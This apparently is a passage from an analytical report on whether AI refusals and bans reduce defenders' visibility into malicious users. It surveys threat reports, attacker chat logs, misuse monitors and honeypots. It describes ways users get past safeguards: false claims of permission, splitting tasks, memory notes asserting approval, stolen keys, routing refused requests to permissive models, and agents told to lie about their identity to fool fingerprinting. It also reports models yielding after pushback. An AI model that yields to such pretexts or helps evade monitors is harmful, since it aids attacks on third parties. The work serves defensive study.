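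OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a second case in which ChatGPT refused some of a group's requests and fulfilled others. It refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as Teacher Li. For the same group of accounts, it edited work reports that explained how the group built credible social media accounts and kept platforms from removing them. OpenAI does not say which came first, so we can't tell from this case whether these users stayed after a refusal.

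### A refusal in Bangui

The Russian-speaking operator behind the Central African radio station also continued after a refusal. The operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to a version that relied on anonymous sources. When Claude pointed out the political weighting in the scheme for scoring the station's journalists, the operator gave the criteria neutral labels and kept scoring.

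This refusal may have prevented more harm than the one in the Takaichi case, because someone a popular radio station calls a militant could be imprisoned or killed. Anthropic does not say whether the operator found another way to publish the names.

However, the refusal does not seem to have been used as a warning sign, even though the request was clearly malicious. It sought to brand named people as militants so that soldiers or police would act against them. Anthropic identified the operation through the tip from All Eyes on Wagner, and does not mention the refusal as playing any part.

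In the chikungunya case, by contrast, the blocked request led Anthropic's staff to investigate, even though the filter had stopped every exchange connected with the grant application. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, covert access to American models. Anthropic probably gets far fewer alerts about enhanced viruses than about slanted journalism, and has more reason to read each one.

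Other users in the same report kept going after refusals. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the Yemeni rocket group's requests, but the group still came back to ask about its failed test. A Chinese operator who was recruiting informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria could not get Claude to help with covert interrogation, but used it to translate and draft messages to the targets. These cases show that some determined users put up with many refusals, but not what share of users do, because the cases don't include those who left at once.

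### What a ban ends

Ordinary people run into refusals too, so a malicious user can't infer from a refusal that anybody has noticed them. They can infer it from a ban, which also ends the provider's record of the user's activity at a moment the provider has chosen, perhaps just before the user would have named a victim.

Providers can sometimes observe banned users again when they return. The developers of the chikungunya platform came back after their ban, using consumer subscriptions under new identities, and Anthropic recognised their activity. Claude was by then helping to edit the project's research outputs, from which Anthropic concluded that the work had gone beyond a funding proposal. As in the Takaichi case, the extra information came from Claude's clerical help.

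OpenAI had a similar experience with "Stop News", a Russian influence operation it first exposed in October 2024. The operators returned and again produced material for the same fake news outlets, which would have made them fairly easy to recognise, but this time they made far fewer images and more scripts for short videos. OpenAI also reports that scam centres very often try to restart after a disruption and change some of their behaviour, probably to avoid detection.

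When a provider refuses a user's request without banning them, the user stays on the same account, so the provider can easily link their later activity to them. A banned user who comes back does so through a new account, and the provider has to recognise that it is the same person. It can't count how often it fails to, because a returning user it doesn't recognise looks like a new customer.

### What a refusal teaches the user

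Refusals may reduce visibility more by changing how the remaining users behave than by driving others away. Users can learn from each refusal roughly what the provider objects to, then reword their request or divide it into requests that look harmless by themselves. The provider can still log everything these users do, but the logs fill up with material that a monitor would pass over. A provider that never refused anything would have less of this problem, because its malicious users would have no refusals to get around.

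There is some evidence that malicious users still get help from models that refuse some of their requests. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who built spying tools with it, but Anthropic admits that its safeguards did less well once the user broke the work into smaller pieces. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer whose direct requests ChatGPT refused, and who mostly used it for pieces of code that were not malicious in themselves. Claude also refused to produce a weekly report for a Chinese user on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for police "control".

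It is hard to say how much the refusals led these users to divide up their work. Programmers do that anyway, and these users might have done the same if Claude and ChatGPT had agreed to everything. Anthropic observed that capable users make their requests look harmless, which suggests that many of them already know to do this without being refused. Refusals would then mainly teach careless users to do it, which still makes detection harder, because careless users are the ones a provider has the best chance of catching.

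When a provider refuses a blunt request, that request stays in the log and can help it interpret later ones. A request for code that reads a browser's saved data is more suspicious from someone who asked for a password stealer the day before than from an unknown user. If a refusal leads the user to try again with milder requests, each one can be harder to judge alone, but the whole series can be easier to judge. Whether refusing increases or reduces visibility therefore depends on whether the provider reviews the requests together.

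### Judging the whole account

OpenAI says that it looks for patterns of behaviour instead of isolated interactions, and researchers have begun to measure how much this helps.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) compared detectors on 336 scenarios, some of them harmful projects that a user had spread over separate conversations. A detector that judged each conversation separately found only 44.6% of the harmful cases (its recall), though 96.2% of its alarms were correct (its precision). The researchers' own detector, also called Magnet, found 75.0% of the harmful cases. Its precision works out at about 95%, so it found more of them without many more false alarms.

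Magnet starts with an expert-written list of the components that a particular kind of attack requires. After each conversation, a language model marks which components the assistant's output contains. The system adds these to a running inventory for that user and never removes any. Once the inventory covers a set fraction of the components for some attack, the system flags the user. It ignores the user's stated reasons. This addresses the worry about disguise fairly directly, because a user who has learned to give a better excuse still ends up with the same components.

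*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) supports the same conclusion with a simpler method. From each user's history of 10 to 400 requests, the system kept up to 30 of the most suspicious and judged them together. Detection improved when the system could use this history.

Isak and Dressman tested only two kinds of harm, phishing and firebombs. A list of known attacks also can't catch one that no expert has written down. Magnet missed a quarter of the harmful cases, even though the users were not trying to defeat it.

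False alarms are a bigger problem than the precision figure suggests. If half of the test scenarios were harmful, a precision of 95% means that Magnet wrongly flagged around 3.5% of the harmless ones. On a service where one user in a thousand is malicious, it would flag about 35 innocent users per thousand and catch the malicious one three times out of four. The real false-alarm rate might be lower, since the harmless scenarios included failed attacks, which look more suspicious than ordinary use. Even so, a provider could use such flags to decide whom to investigate, but they would be too unreliable to justify a ban.

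Timing is another problem. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 set-ups for monitoring AI agents on about 6,200 transcripts. The monitors distinguished harmful transcripts from harmless ones well, even when the user had divided up the task. Given one of each, their recommended approach ranked the harmful transcript as more suspicious about 95% of the time.

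Pramod and colleagues then checked whether the first alarm came in time to be useful, meaning after the agent first committed to something harmful and before it finished the job. In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and mails off the stolen data at message 68, so an alarm at message 71 is too late for prevention. Every monitor did poorly by this measure on divided tasks. The study covered single transcripts, so its figures may not hold for accounts with months of history. A late alarm does nothing for a hospital whose passwords have already been stolen, but it can still show investigators who the user is and what they took, which is much of the case for keeping visibility.

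### When an account is not a person

Both studies of user histories assume that the provider can trace requests to a single user, but real accounts often don't allow this. The person behind the fake headlines in rural Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, so a detector that examined one account at a time would have had at most a fraction of the operation to analyze. Anthropic did link those accounts, and OpenAI linked the malware developer's, so this is sometimes possible. Isak and Dressman suggest using payment details or device information to link accounts, but they have not tested how well this works against someone trying to avoid it.

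Conversely, one account can mix the activity of several people. Anthropic investigated an account belonging to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them used Claude for about an hour to draft a grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox. A detector that combined all the activity in that account would have treated the customers as one person. Stolen credentials cause a similar problem. A French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties ran a month-long campaign using other people's keys to Claude, which mixed the attacks with the owners' legitimate work.

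Under zero data retention, a provider may have no history of requests to add up. The platform behind the chikungunya application used a zero-retention service to hide what its customers were asking. The provider of such a service can still refuse individual requests, but it can't easily compare today's request with last month's. Users learn from its refusals what to avoid, while it keeps no record of what they asked.

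Even a complete history covers only what a user does with one provider. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that malicious users rarely stick to one platform and may use different models at different stages of their work. OpenAI saw the draft plan for the Takaichi campaign and, about two weeks later, the report on its progress, but the work in between happened elsewhere.

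## Where refused and banned users go

A user whom a provider has refused or banned can do one of five things:

- give up
- keep the same account and reword the request
- return to the same provider through a new account or somebody else's access
- move to another company's hosted model
- run an open-weight model on private machines

The argument that refusals cost defenders visibility fully applies only when a user moves to a private model, because then no AI company has a log. A user who rewords a request or returns with a stolen key stays in the first provider's records, though the stolen key puts the activity under someone else's name. A user who switches to another company's hosted model disappears from the first provider's view, but the second provider can still see them if it is looking. A user who gives up also disappears from the logs, but there is no longer an attack to detect.

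When a user stops using an account after a refusal, the provider can't tell whether they lost interest, bought another account or downloaded a model. Most of the evidence therefore comes from attackers' own machines, criminal forums and providers' descriptions of users they caught again.

### Giving up

The evidence is thinnest for users who give up. Someone who asks a model for a phishing email, gets a refusal and drops the idea will not appear in a threat report and probably won't write about it on a forum. There may be many such people, since novices who turn to AI because it makes crime easy have less reason to continue once it becomes difficult.

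A provider could estimate how many users refusals drive away. Filters usually score each request and block those above a threshold, so the provider could compare how many users with requests just above the threshold and how many with requests just below it were still active a month later. This would quantify the second premise, though it would not show where the users who left had gone. Anthropic's September 2026 report gives no such figure.

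### Rewording the request

The most direct evidence of what attackers do after a refusal comes from a study of attackers' AI conversations that Cisco Talos published in August 2026. Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor leave a record of the user's prompts on the machine where they run. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, Talos collected many of these records, which attackers had exposed online by mistake. Unlike threat reports, these records can include activity that the provider did not notice.

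Talos found that safeguards gave little protection. Users mostly got past them by claiming to own the target or to have permission, and some said they were in a hacking contest or a bug bounty programme, in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws. Others divided the work between sessions. One fraudster, probably Russian-speaking, saved a note in the model's memory stating that all targets were approved in advance, to avoid having to argue the point in each new session.

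One man wanted to send test emails to tens of millions of addresses to find out which still worked. The model objected that many of the recipients had never signed up with his company and that the emails were close to phishing. He replied that the company once had about 50 million users. The model accepted this without proof and dismissed the other companies' names on his lists as labels his staff must have chosen.

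Another user was building a tool to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. The model wrote a basic version but began to object once the user seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The user repeatedly insisted that the devices were their own virtual machines, and was still arguing after a long run of refusals.

It makes sense for a refused user to claim permission before trying a private model, because the claim takes one sentence and setting up the model takes considerably longer. Anthropic saw the same behaviour in the Turkish company that built an election-manipulation platform for Malaysia. When Claude refused parts of the work, the user negotiated milder wording and continued. The user who planned the campaign against Sanae Takaichi also stayed with OpenAI after a refusal.

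Refusals that are easy to get around prevent little harm, but they also drive few users away, so defenders lose little visibility. If providers make refusals harder to get around, more users will have a reason to leave, so the second premise may become more accurate as safeguards improve.

We can't estimate from the Talos study what share of users reword their requests and what share leave. Talos does not give the number of attackers in its collection, and the records came mainly from tools that connect to hosted models. Attackers who had already moved to private models would often have left no such records, and careful attackers would not have exposed theirs.

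### What criminals say on forums

*Dark AI* (2026), by the Russian security company BI.ZONE, gives a rough count of what criminals discuss, based on more than 7,400 posts about AI on underground sites. More than 77% of the posts were about getting around the restrictions on public models, and 22% were about uncensored models, which have few or no safeguards.

That ratio probably overstates how many criminals stay with public models. A trick for getting past a safeguard may stop working when the provider updates its model, and users then need to ask for a new trick. BI.ZONE saw a surge of discussion after several major releases in late 2025. A downloaded model keeps working, so its users have less to ask about. Forum users also discuss many things they never do.

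ReliaQuest also reviewed forums but came to a different view. *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* describes users moving from asking how to beat safeguards to asking which model has the fewest constraints. One Russian-speaking user complained that censorship had made GPT models "unusable for a long time now". ReliaQuest thinks the more lasting preference "appears to be shifting" towards uncensored open-weight models such as Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral. In its press release (2026), the company states without hedging that criminals' preference "has shifted".

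ReliaQuest supports this with quoted posts but gives no counts, so nobody can check it against BI.ZONE's figures. Both could be right if they read different forums, or if uncensored models are becoming more popular from a low base. BI.ZONE's percentages cover the whole sample, so they don't show how the discussion is changing over time.

All these firms sell security products and benefit when criminal AI looks alarming, but some of their findings are reassuring. BI.ZONE concluded that attacks could not yet be fully automated, and ReliaQuest argued that even imperfect safeguards are worthwhile because criminals do worse work when pushed onto weaker models.

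### Returning under another name

Banned users often come back to the same provider, and some have other accounts ready before they are banned. Anthropic describes how the Chinese company Alibaba used two large pools of fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's reasoning to train its own models. When Anthropic banned the first pool, of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Most criminals couldn't afford that many accounts, but they can buy or steal access to them one at a time.

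A common method is to steal an API key, a string of characters the provider uses to identify which customer to bill when a program calls the model. The French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties wrote a scanner that searched public software packages for keys left in them by mistake. The scanner tested each key and then rotated through the ones that worked.

Other attackers took keys from their victims. A Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel booking sites tricked an AI company's automated testing system into revealing its keys to several providers' models. The attacker's software then switched to those keys automatically. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks, and in that time broke into a French retail chain and continued attacking a nonprofit.

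Anthropic points out that an attacker can resell a stolen key, use it for computing at the owner's expense, or make their activity look like the owner's. An attacker who has never been refused or banned could want one for any of these reasons. The cases show that a banned user can get back in fairly easily, but they don't show how often attackers steal keys because they were banned.

Stolen access is plentiful. *Inside the underground market for AI access*, by the login-security company Okta, examines a free sample of data that criminals posted on Telegram in August 2026 to attract subscribers. The data came from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and included thousands of session tokens that were still valid. A session token keeps someone logged in, so a thief who copies it can often use the account without a password. Okta considers this kind of abuse harder, but not impossible,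 to detect.

Some sellers offer less restricted accounts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for vetted security staff. ReliaQuest found a seller who first advertised such accounts for $140 and later for up to $600, citing high demand. Another forum user claimed to have paid $500 for one. ReliaQuest could not verify the offers. If they are real, a refused user can buy access to a less restricted version of the same model, and the provider would still have the logs. But the provider expects vetted defenders to ask about breaking into networks, so the requests would look much less suspicious than from an ordinary account.

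Banned users who buy access to Claude from a reseller may unknowingly end up using another model. A group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Their software also stole customers' Anthropic logins, which the group then sold.

When a user returns to the original service by any of these routes, the provider can still read the requests, though it may not connect them with the earlier account and may at first suspect an innocent customer. The provider therefore loses less visibility than the argument implies, at least where it keeps logs and somebody notices odd activity on the account.

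### Moving to another company's model

The clearest evidence that safeguards make users switch models comes from Zhipu, a company that sells the GLM models outside China as Z.ai. Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills by collecting its answers to security puzzles. According to Anthropic, Fable's safeguards spoiled the attempt and Zhipu gave up on it. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

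Unlike in most other cases, Anthropic knew the reason for the move, and it could still see part of what Zhipu did next because Opus 4.6 is its own model. Anthropic's filters similarly confined the bird flu researcher mentioned earlier to its weakest models. A provider that refuses on its strongest model but leaves a weaker one more open may push some users to the weaker one, where the provider gives them less help and keeps the same records. This only works as long as the weaker model is too weak to do much damage. Zhipu was also gathering material before the release of its own open-weight model, GLM-5.3, so any hacking skill it copied could end up on private machines.

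A more worrying example is the platform that gave virologists covert access to American models. Its developers built a fallback that used a competitor's more permissive model for requests Claude would probably refuse. Before deploying a new version, they ran a test that failed if any of those requests reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code, which the developers had presented as a fix for excessive refusals.

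A blocked grant application had led Anthropic to this platform. With the fallback, a similar application would go straight to the competitor, and Anthropic would have no blocked request to investigate. It would still see the platform's harmless requests, but those are the least useful. The competitor might keep a record of the rest. Anthropic had shared its findings with the other affected AI companies, but it does not report whether any of them caught the later requests.

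Many criminal AI brands also depend on ordinary providers. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) found that most of these services add a new interface and instructions to a commercial model, or adapt an open-weight one, rather than building their own. The original WormGPT, an early chatbot for criminals, closed in 2023, and services now using its name often pass requests to models such as Grok or Mixtral. At the cheap end of the market, according to Rapid7, free tools and stolen access to legitimate services are often still the default.

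If a seller builds its service on a hosted model like Grok, the model's provider receives every customer's requests through the seller's account. When a fraudster pays for "WormGPT" to escape monitoring, another company may still log the requests, mixed with those of the seller's other customers. BI.ZONE's figures suggest that this is fairly common. It estimates that about 30% of the uncensored models on offer are public models with ready-made instructions for bypassing their safeguards, and the rest are open-source models retrained to produce malicious material.

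A user who chooses a Chinese provider may still have their requests sent to an American one. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, including those of someone working with data from a Russian defence agency.

### Moving to a private model

The Talos study shows only one user abandoning a model after it refused, a Spanish-speaking attacker who had built an AI agent to find flaws in small apps inside the messaging service Telegram. The agent, called Alex, had its own memory and standing instructions. The first model objected to the work, and the attacker spent a lot of time trying to persuade it before switching to an uncensored model, which worked through the targets quickly. In at least one attack, the agent copied an app's database containing more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records.

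This case fits the visibility argument. The refusal delayed the attacker, but the attack went ahead and the first model's provider could no longer follow it. However, Talos does not say whether the uncensored model ran on the attacker's own machine or on a service that could have kept a log. This is also a single case, and most attackers in the same collection got what they wanted without switching models.

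The evidence that capable groups run private models is better, though it doesn't show that refusals are the cause. Anthropic banned a Chinese military researcher who was using Claude to write software for suppressing air defences, including a scenario with 12 targets in Taiwan. The researcher had also connected the software to a model running on an internal network. The surveillance platform in Mali also relied on a local model, and the user behind the Takaichi plan kept using ChatGPT while colleagues tried local models.

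In these cases, people used hosted and private models side by side. A likely reason is that the hosted model was better at difficult design work, while the private one could handle data the users wanted to keep on their own network. If so, a provider that never refused them would still not have seen the most sensitive part of the work.

The criminals in ReliaQuest's forum review also liked open-weight models because they found them more predictable, could run them locally for privacy, and did not have to rely on a provider to keep a session open. Fewer refusals would make hosted models more predictable, but not private. Users fear being cut off because of bans as well as refusals, so a provider that stopped refusing but kept banning would remove only part of the reason to leave.

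### What leaving costs the user

The best open-weight models are some months behind the best hosted ones, and the size of the gap depends on the test.

On December 3, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that the best closed models had already achieved. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. These scores measure general ability, which matters less to a hacker than hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

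The model that leads overall may not be the best choice for an attacker. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before release. Someone with the weights could try to train the ability back in, but that takes skill and money that many criminals don't have.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, shows in more detail what a few months' difference means in practice. The institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. The institute also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack required 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got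 as far in that test as Opus 4.5, which had come out nearly seven months earlier.

The hacker in Addis Ababa used two models, one of which was Opus 4.5. By June 2026, when Z.ai released GLM-5.2, someone like him could have downloaded a model that did about as well as Opus 4.5 on AISI's network test, and so could have switched for that sort of crime without losing much capability. The comparison is imperfect because AISI's networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack, and the test doesn't measure how well a model copes with an unskilled user's vague instructions.

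Other comparisons suggest a bigger gap. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were about four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so secret tests may be a better guide to how a model handles an unfamiliar network.

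The models that criminals use also seem to be much worse than the best ones. BI.ZONE tested the most popular uncensored models and found that none could produce a ready-to-use tool. The best scripts were well structured but had broken parts, and the worst did not run. This is hard to reconcile with AISI's results unless the popular models are smaller, older or damaged by the removal of their safeguards. BI.ZONE does not name the models, so we can't tell which explanation is right. Whatever the reason, the published gap is a minimum, and an ordinary fraudster who leaves a hosted model may lose much more than six months of progress.

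Hardware is part of the reason. Kimi K3, on which K3.1 Pro appears to be based, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Even heavily compressed to four bits each, they would take up about 1.4 terabytes, more than the roughly 1.1 terabytes of memory on the eight Nvidia H200 chips that Saxe imagined in a warehouse. A criminal with a good gaming computer has to use a far smaller model. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models of that size trailed the best models by a year or less.

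Users who rent access to a model don't need their own hardware. At the developers' advertised prices, a long attack on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices are for hosted access, so the cheapest way to use a good open-weight model may not give the user privacy. Defenders gain visibility only if the host keeps logs, checks them and is willing to share what it finds.

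Despite these drawbacks, the user gets a model that rarely refuses. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again. One forum user quoted by ReliaQuest considered even the smartest model "useless for our purposes if you can't bypass its restrictions". The six-month gap is no reason for a user to stay with a hosted model that refuses them every time.

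A model that is six months behind can also be good enough for some crimes. When a software maker publishes a security fix before sending the update to users, an attacker can study the fix to work out the flaw. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could do this for Firefox, turning fixes into working one-click attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

### What crime research suggests

Criminologists have studied a similar question for decades. If burglary becomes harder on one street, burglars might move to the next one, change their methods, targets or hours, or turn to another kind of crime. Researchers call these responses displacement. Displacement is partial when the new crimes are fewer than the ones prevented. The opposite effect, diffusion of benefits, occurs when crime also falls in places or forms that the preventive measure did not cover, perhaps because offenders overestimate its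 reach.

Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder or riskier. The evaluations included 574 checks for either displacement, in which offenders shift their crimes in response to a measure, or diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls beyond the measure's target. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks and diffusion in 27%. In 13 of the studies, researchers could compare the crime that had moved to other places with the crime prevented. Where crime did move, the increase elsewhere tended to be smaller than the reduction, so crime still fell overall.

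The 26% is the share of checks that found some displacement, not the share of offenders who moved, and it can't replace the missing figure on refused AI users. Some evaluators may also have missed displacement because they looked in the wrong place. Still, the review is good evidence against assuming that offenders always move, which is roughly the assumption behind the claim that restrictions only push attackers elsewhere.

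Diffusion of benefits plausibly occurs among AI companies too. For example, a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the fake posts in Kenya, so a ban at one company resulted in a ban at the other. Forum complaints that GPT models have become useless might also discourage readers who would have succeeded if they had tried, though nobody has measured this.

The comparison with burglary has limits, mainly because users can switch models much more easily than burglars can switch neighbourhoods. Each burglar who moves has to get to the new area and learn it, but once one person strips the safeguards from an open-weight model, thousands can download the result. ReliaQuest found forum threads devoted to ranking uncensored models. The virologists' platform made moving even easier by switching models automatically, perhaps without its users noticing.

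It is also harder to see where AI users have gone, because a researcher can count burglaries in the surrounding streets but not the phishing emails that people write on private machines. Guerette and Bowers asked whether crime fell, whereas the visibility argument is about who can observe the crime that remains. If a refusal stops three fraudsters and sends a fourth to a private model, a criminologist would call it a success, but defenders would have lost sight of the fourth, who is probably the most determined.

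The alternatives to a hosted model also improve every few months, whereas the neighbouring street stays much the same during a burglary study. AISI's earlier tests put open-weight models released between January and September 2025 six to ten months behind on hacking, compared with four to seven months for the models it tested in 2026. A refused user who found no good enough alternative in 2025 might find one now, so any estimate of how many users leave would need regular updating.

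## What defenders can still see after a user leaves

When a malicious user leaves a provider, the provider stops receiving their prompts. Defenders as a whole lose less visibility, because a hacker still has to break into someone's computers, a fraudster has to contact people, and a propagandist has to publish. The third premise, that defenders can no longer see users who have left, is therefore wrong as a general claim. It is more plausible that, without the provider's logs, defenders usually discover an operation later and learn less about what the user intended.

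Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports that an Iranian state hacking group asked Gemini, Google's AI model, for help with a script for running commands remotely. The group mistakenly included its control server's address and an encryption key in the script, and Google used what it learned to disrupt the wider campaign. Someone who examined an infected computer might have found the same address, but only after the infection.

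How much the delay matters depends on the crime. Learning about a phishing campaign a week late means more stolen passwords, while learning too late that someone is making a virus more dangerous could mean an outbreak. Work on such a virus may also leave hardly any outside traces beforehand, apart from orders for laboratory supplies.

### Traces on victims' systems

An attacked computer may hold malware, login records and copies of the attacker's commands. Investigators can read these without an AI company's help. ReliaQuest, for example, found the hotel Wi-Fi attacks apparently without access to anyone's AI logs.

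Evidence of this kind normally appears after an attack begins, but defenders sometimes find an attacker's tools before anyone has used them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who were planning to exploit a previously unknown flaw on many systems at once. Google found their script, which bypassed two-factor authentication (the second check after a password) in a popular tool for managing computer systems. Google alerted the tool's maker and thinks this may have prevented the attack.

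Google does not believe the criminals used Gemini, so it presumably had no prompts to read. It inferred that an AI model had helped write the script because the code had textbook formatting, unusually thorough comments and a made-up severity score. This is the best public counterexample to the third premise, since defenders found a planned attack without the logs of the model that helped prepare it. But Google does not explain how it got the script, so we can't tell how often defenders could repeat this. Google also runs a large business investigating break-ins, which gives it a wider view than most defenders.

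Clues in the code can show that a model helped, but they reveal little about who used it. Suspected Russian hackers used malware called CANFAIL against Ukrainian organisations, and its code still contained a model's comments explaining that some blocks did nothing. An attacker can delete such comments in a minute. Another program, LONGSTREAM, checked the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places, apparently to look harmless. As more honest programmers use AI, code that looks machine-written becomes less suspicious.

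### Companies that rent out open-weight models

A user who switches to an open-weight model may still run it through a hosting company that receives every prompt. In June 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group found the Russian group APT28 using malware called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. Through Hugging Face's service, the malware sent requests to Qwen2.5-Coder, a Chinese open-weight model, for commands that would collect details of the victim's computer and copy the victim's documents. It then ran whatever came back. The hackers had probably stolen the access tokens they used.

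Hugging Face could in principle have noticed the theft while it was happening. But an IT department might ask the model for similar commands, so the host would probably need a copy of the malware to know what to look for. It could then search its records for the exact wording of the malware's prompts. Because PROMPTSTEAL ran on victims' computers, the network addresses in those records might lead to other victims. Google does not report whether anyone tried this. The host would also have missed the earlier stages, when the hackers chose their targets and wrote the malware. If a user runs the model on a private machine, no host has records to search.

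### Criminal forums and careless attackers

Forums can show defenders what criminals are buying before they use it. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that almost every notable AI tool advertised on the English- and Russian-language forums it follows offered help with phishing. An email company could use these adverts to prepare for new kinds of phishing, but could not tell from them whom the buyers would target. Adverts can also mislead. Xanthorox was advertised as an independent model but, according to Google, relied partly on jailbroken commercial ones. Forums also reveal little about groups that write their own tools and have no reason to discuss them with strangers.

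The closest substitute for a provider's logs is often the saved conversations on the attacker's own machine, like those Cisco Talos collected. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites another case, in which the security company Palo Alto Networks found logs and settings files that an attacker had exposed by accident, and learned from them that the attacker was running a DeepSeek model in a program called Hermes Agent.

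Files on an attacker's machine can contain plans, targets and failed attempts, even if the model ran privately, so they are the only outside source that can match a provider's record of an operation. But defenders get these files only if police seize the machine or the attacker carelessly exposes them, which may not happen until after the attack.

### Decoy AI servers

People who want to use an open-weight model but lack the hardware can use somebody else's without permission. Ollama, a popular program for running models, does not require a password by default. Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, lists nearly 20,000 copies that anyone can reach. An attacker who uses one needs no account with a provider and pays nothing. Defenders can observe some of these attackers by setting up a honeypot, a fake server that records what visitors do.

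Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *OllamaDrama*, ran four such decoys, two with a cloud company in Frankfurt and two on a university network. None had a real model behind it. At each site, one decoy gave a fixed reply to every prompt, while the other kept track of what a visitor had done and could handle simple requests, such as repeating a word or doing a sum. The decoys also paused before replying, as a real server would.

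From June 29 to September 20, 2026, the decoys recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 network addresses. In about 79% of the interactions, visitors only asked for details such as which models the server had. Visitors also sent about 56,000 prompts, more than half of which were arithmetic problems such as seven times eight, probably to check that a model was there. Only 19 of the prompts, or about one in 3,000, were plainly harmful, such as a request for a methamphetamine recipe.

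Other visitors attacked the server itself, trying to read its passwords, make it mine cryptocurrency or plant a message demanding a bitcoin donation. The decoys received 501 requests to download models altered so that they would not refuse. Elzer and colleagues saw nobody using the decoys to attack third parties.

The experiment is only weak evidence that few refused hackers end up on exposed servers, because a visitor who wanted help with malware would have received a useless reply and had no reason to stay. The sums look like a test that visitors ran before doing anything else, and the simpler decoys would have failed it. Visitors also sent 172 standing instructions telling the model to pose as a stronger one, such as GLM-5.2. Someone selling fake access to better models would have reason to do this, though Elzer and colleagues don't suggest it.

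A decoy with a working model could record a user's plans much as a provider does, but its operators would then be helping the attacker, as a provider would if it offered decoys to its own users. They would also have only the user's network address, whereas a provider may have an email address and payment details. A decoy of this sort can't observe someone who runs a model at home.

Skilled attackers may avoid honeypots, which are decoy systems set up to attract attacks. *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a review of honeypot research, found that most honeypots on the open internet attract large amounts of unsophisticated traffic. It cites a study that found over 19,000 honeypots online by looking for 20 telltale default responses. Like threat reports, honeypots therefore mostly catch careless people.

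### Identifying the model from the attack

Pasquini and colleagues tried to identify both the AI model carrying out an attack and its harness, the program that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. They observed only the system under attack.

One of their traps is a fake server offering passwords and keys for electricity substations. To get them, the attacking agent must name the model it runs on, as if this were a routine technical requirement. It must also write several short documents, such as an operator's log entry, which the researchers compare with samples from known models. Agents often begin by naming a retired model such as GPT-4o, so the method skips common false answers and accepts the first plausible name. If there isn't one, it relies on the writing style.

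The researchers tested 15 models on seven kinds of attack, from finding flaws to stealing data. On the two traps that used both an agent's stated name and its writing style, the method identified the right model in 90% to 92% of runs, compared with about 7% for guessing. Most of this success came from agents that told the truth about their names. The stated name alone was enough in 84% to 90% of runs, depending on the trap, while writing style alone was enough in only 36% to 54%.

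Another trap identifies the harness. It leaves a request unanswered for 150 seconds and records when the attacker's software stops waiting. It also leaks credentials that some harnesses shorten before the model reads them, so an agent may try to log in with a shortened password. In 92% of runs, the researchers used several such tests to identify which of four harnesses the attacker was using.

An attacker who knows about the method can tell the agent to lie about which model it is. When the researchers instructed six models to give a false name, the agents did so in 92% of runs, and the combined method's accuracy fell to 8%. Writing style alone still identified the right model 77% of the time. The researchers suggest trusting a stated name only if they have writing samples from that model, which raised the combined method's accuracy to 79%. But every false name in this test belonged to a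 model for which they had no samples. A false name would pass the check if it belonged to a model they had sampled, so the 79% probably overstates how well the method would work against an attacker who had read the paper.

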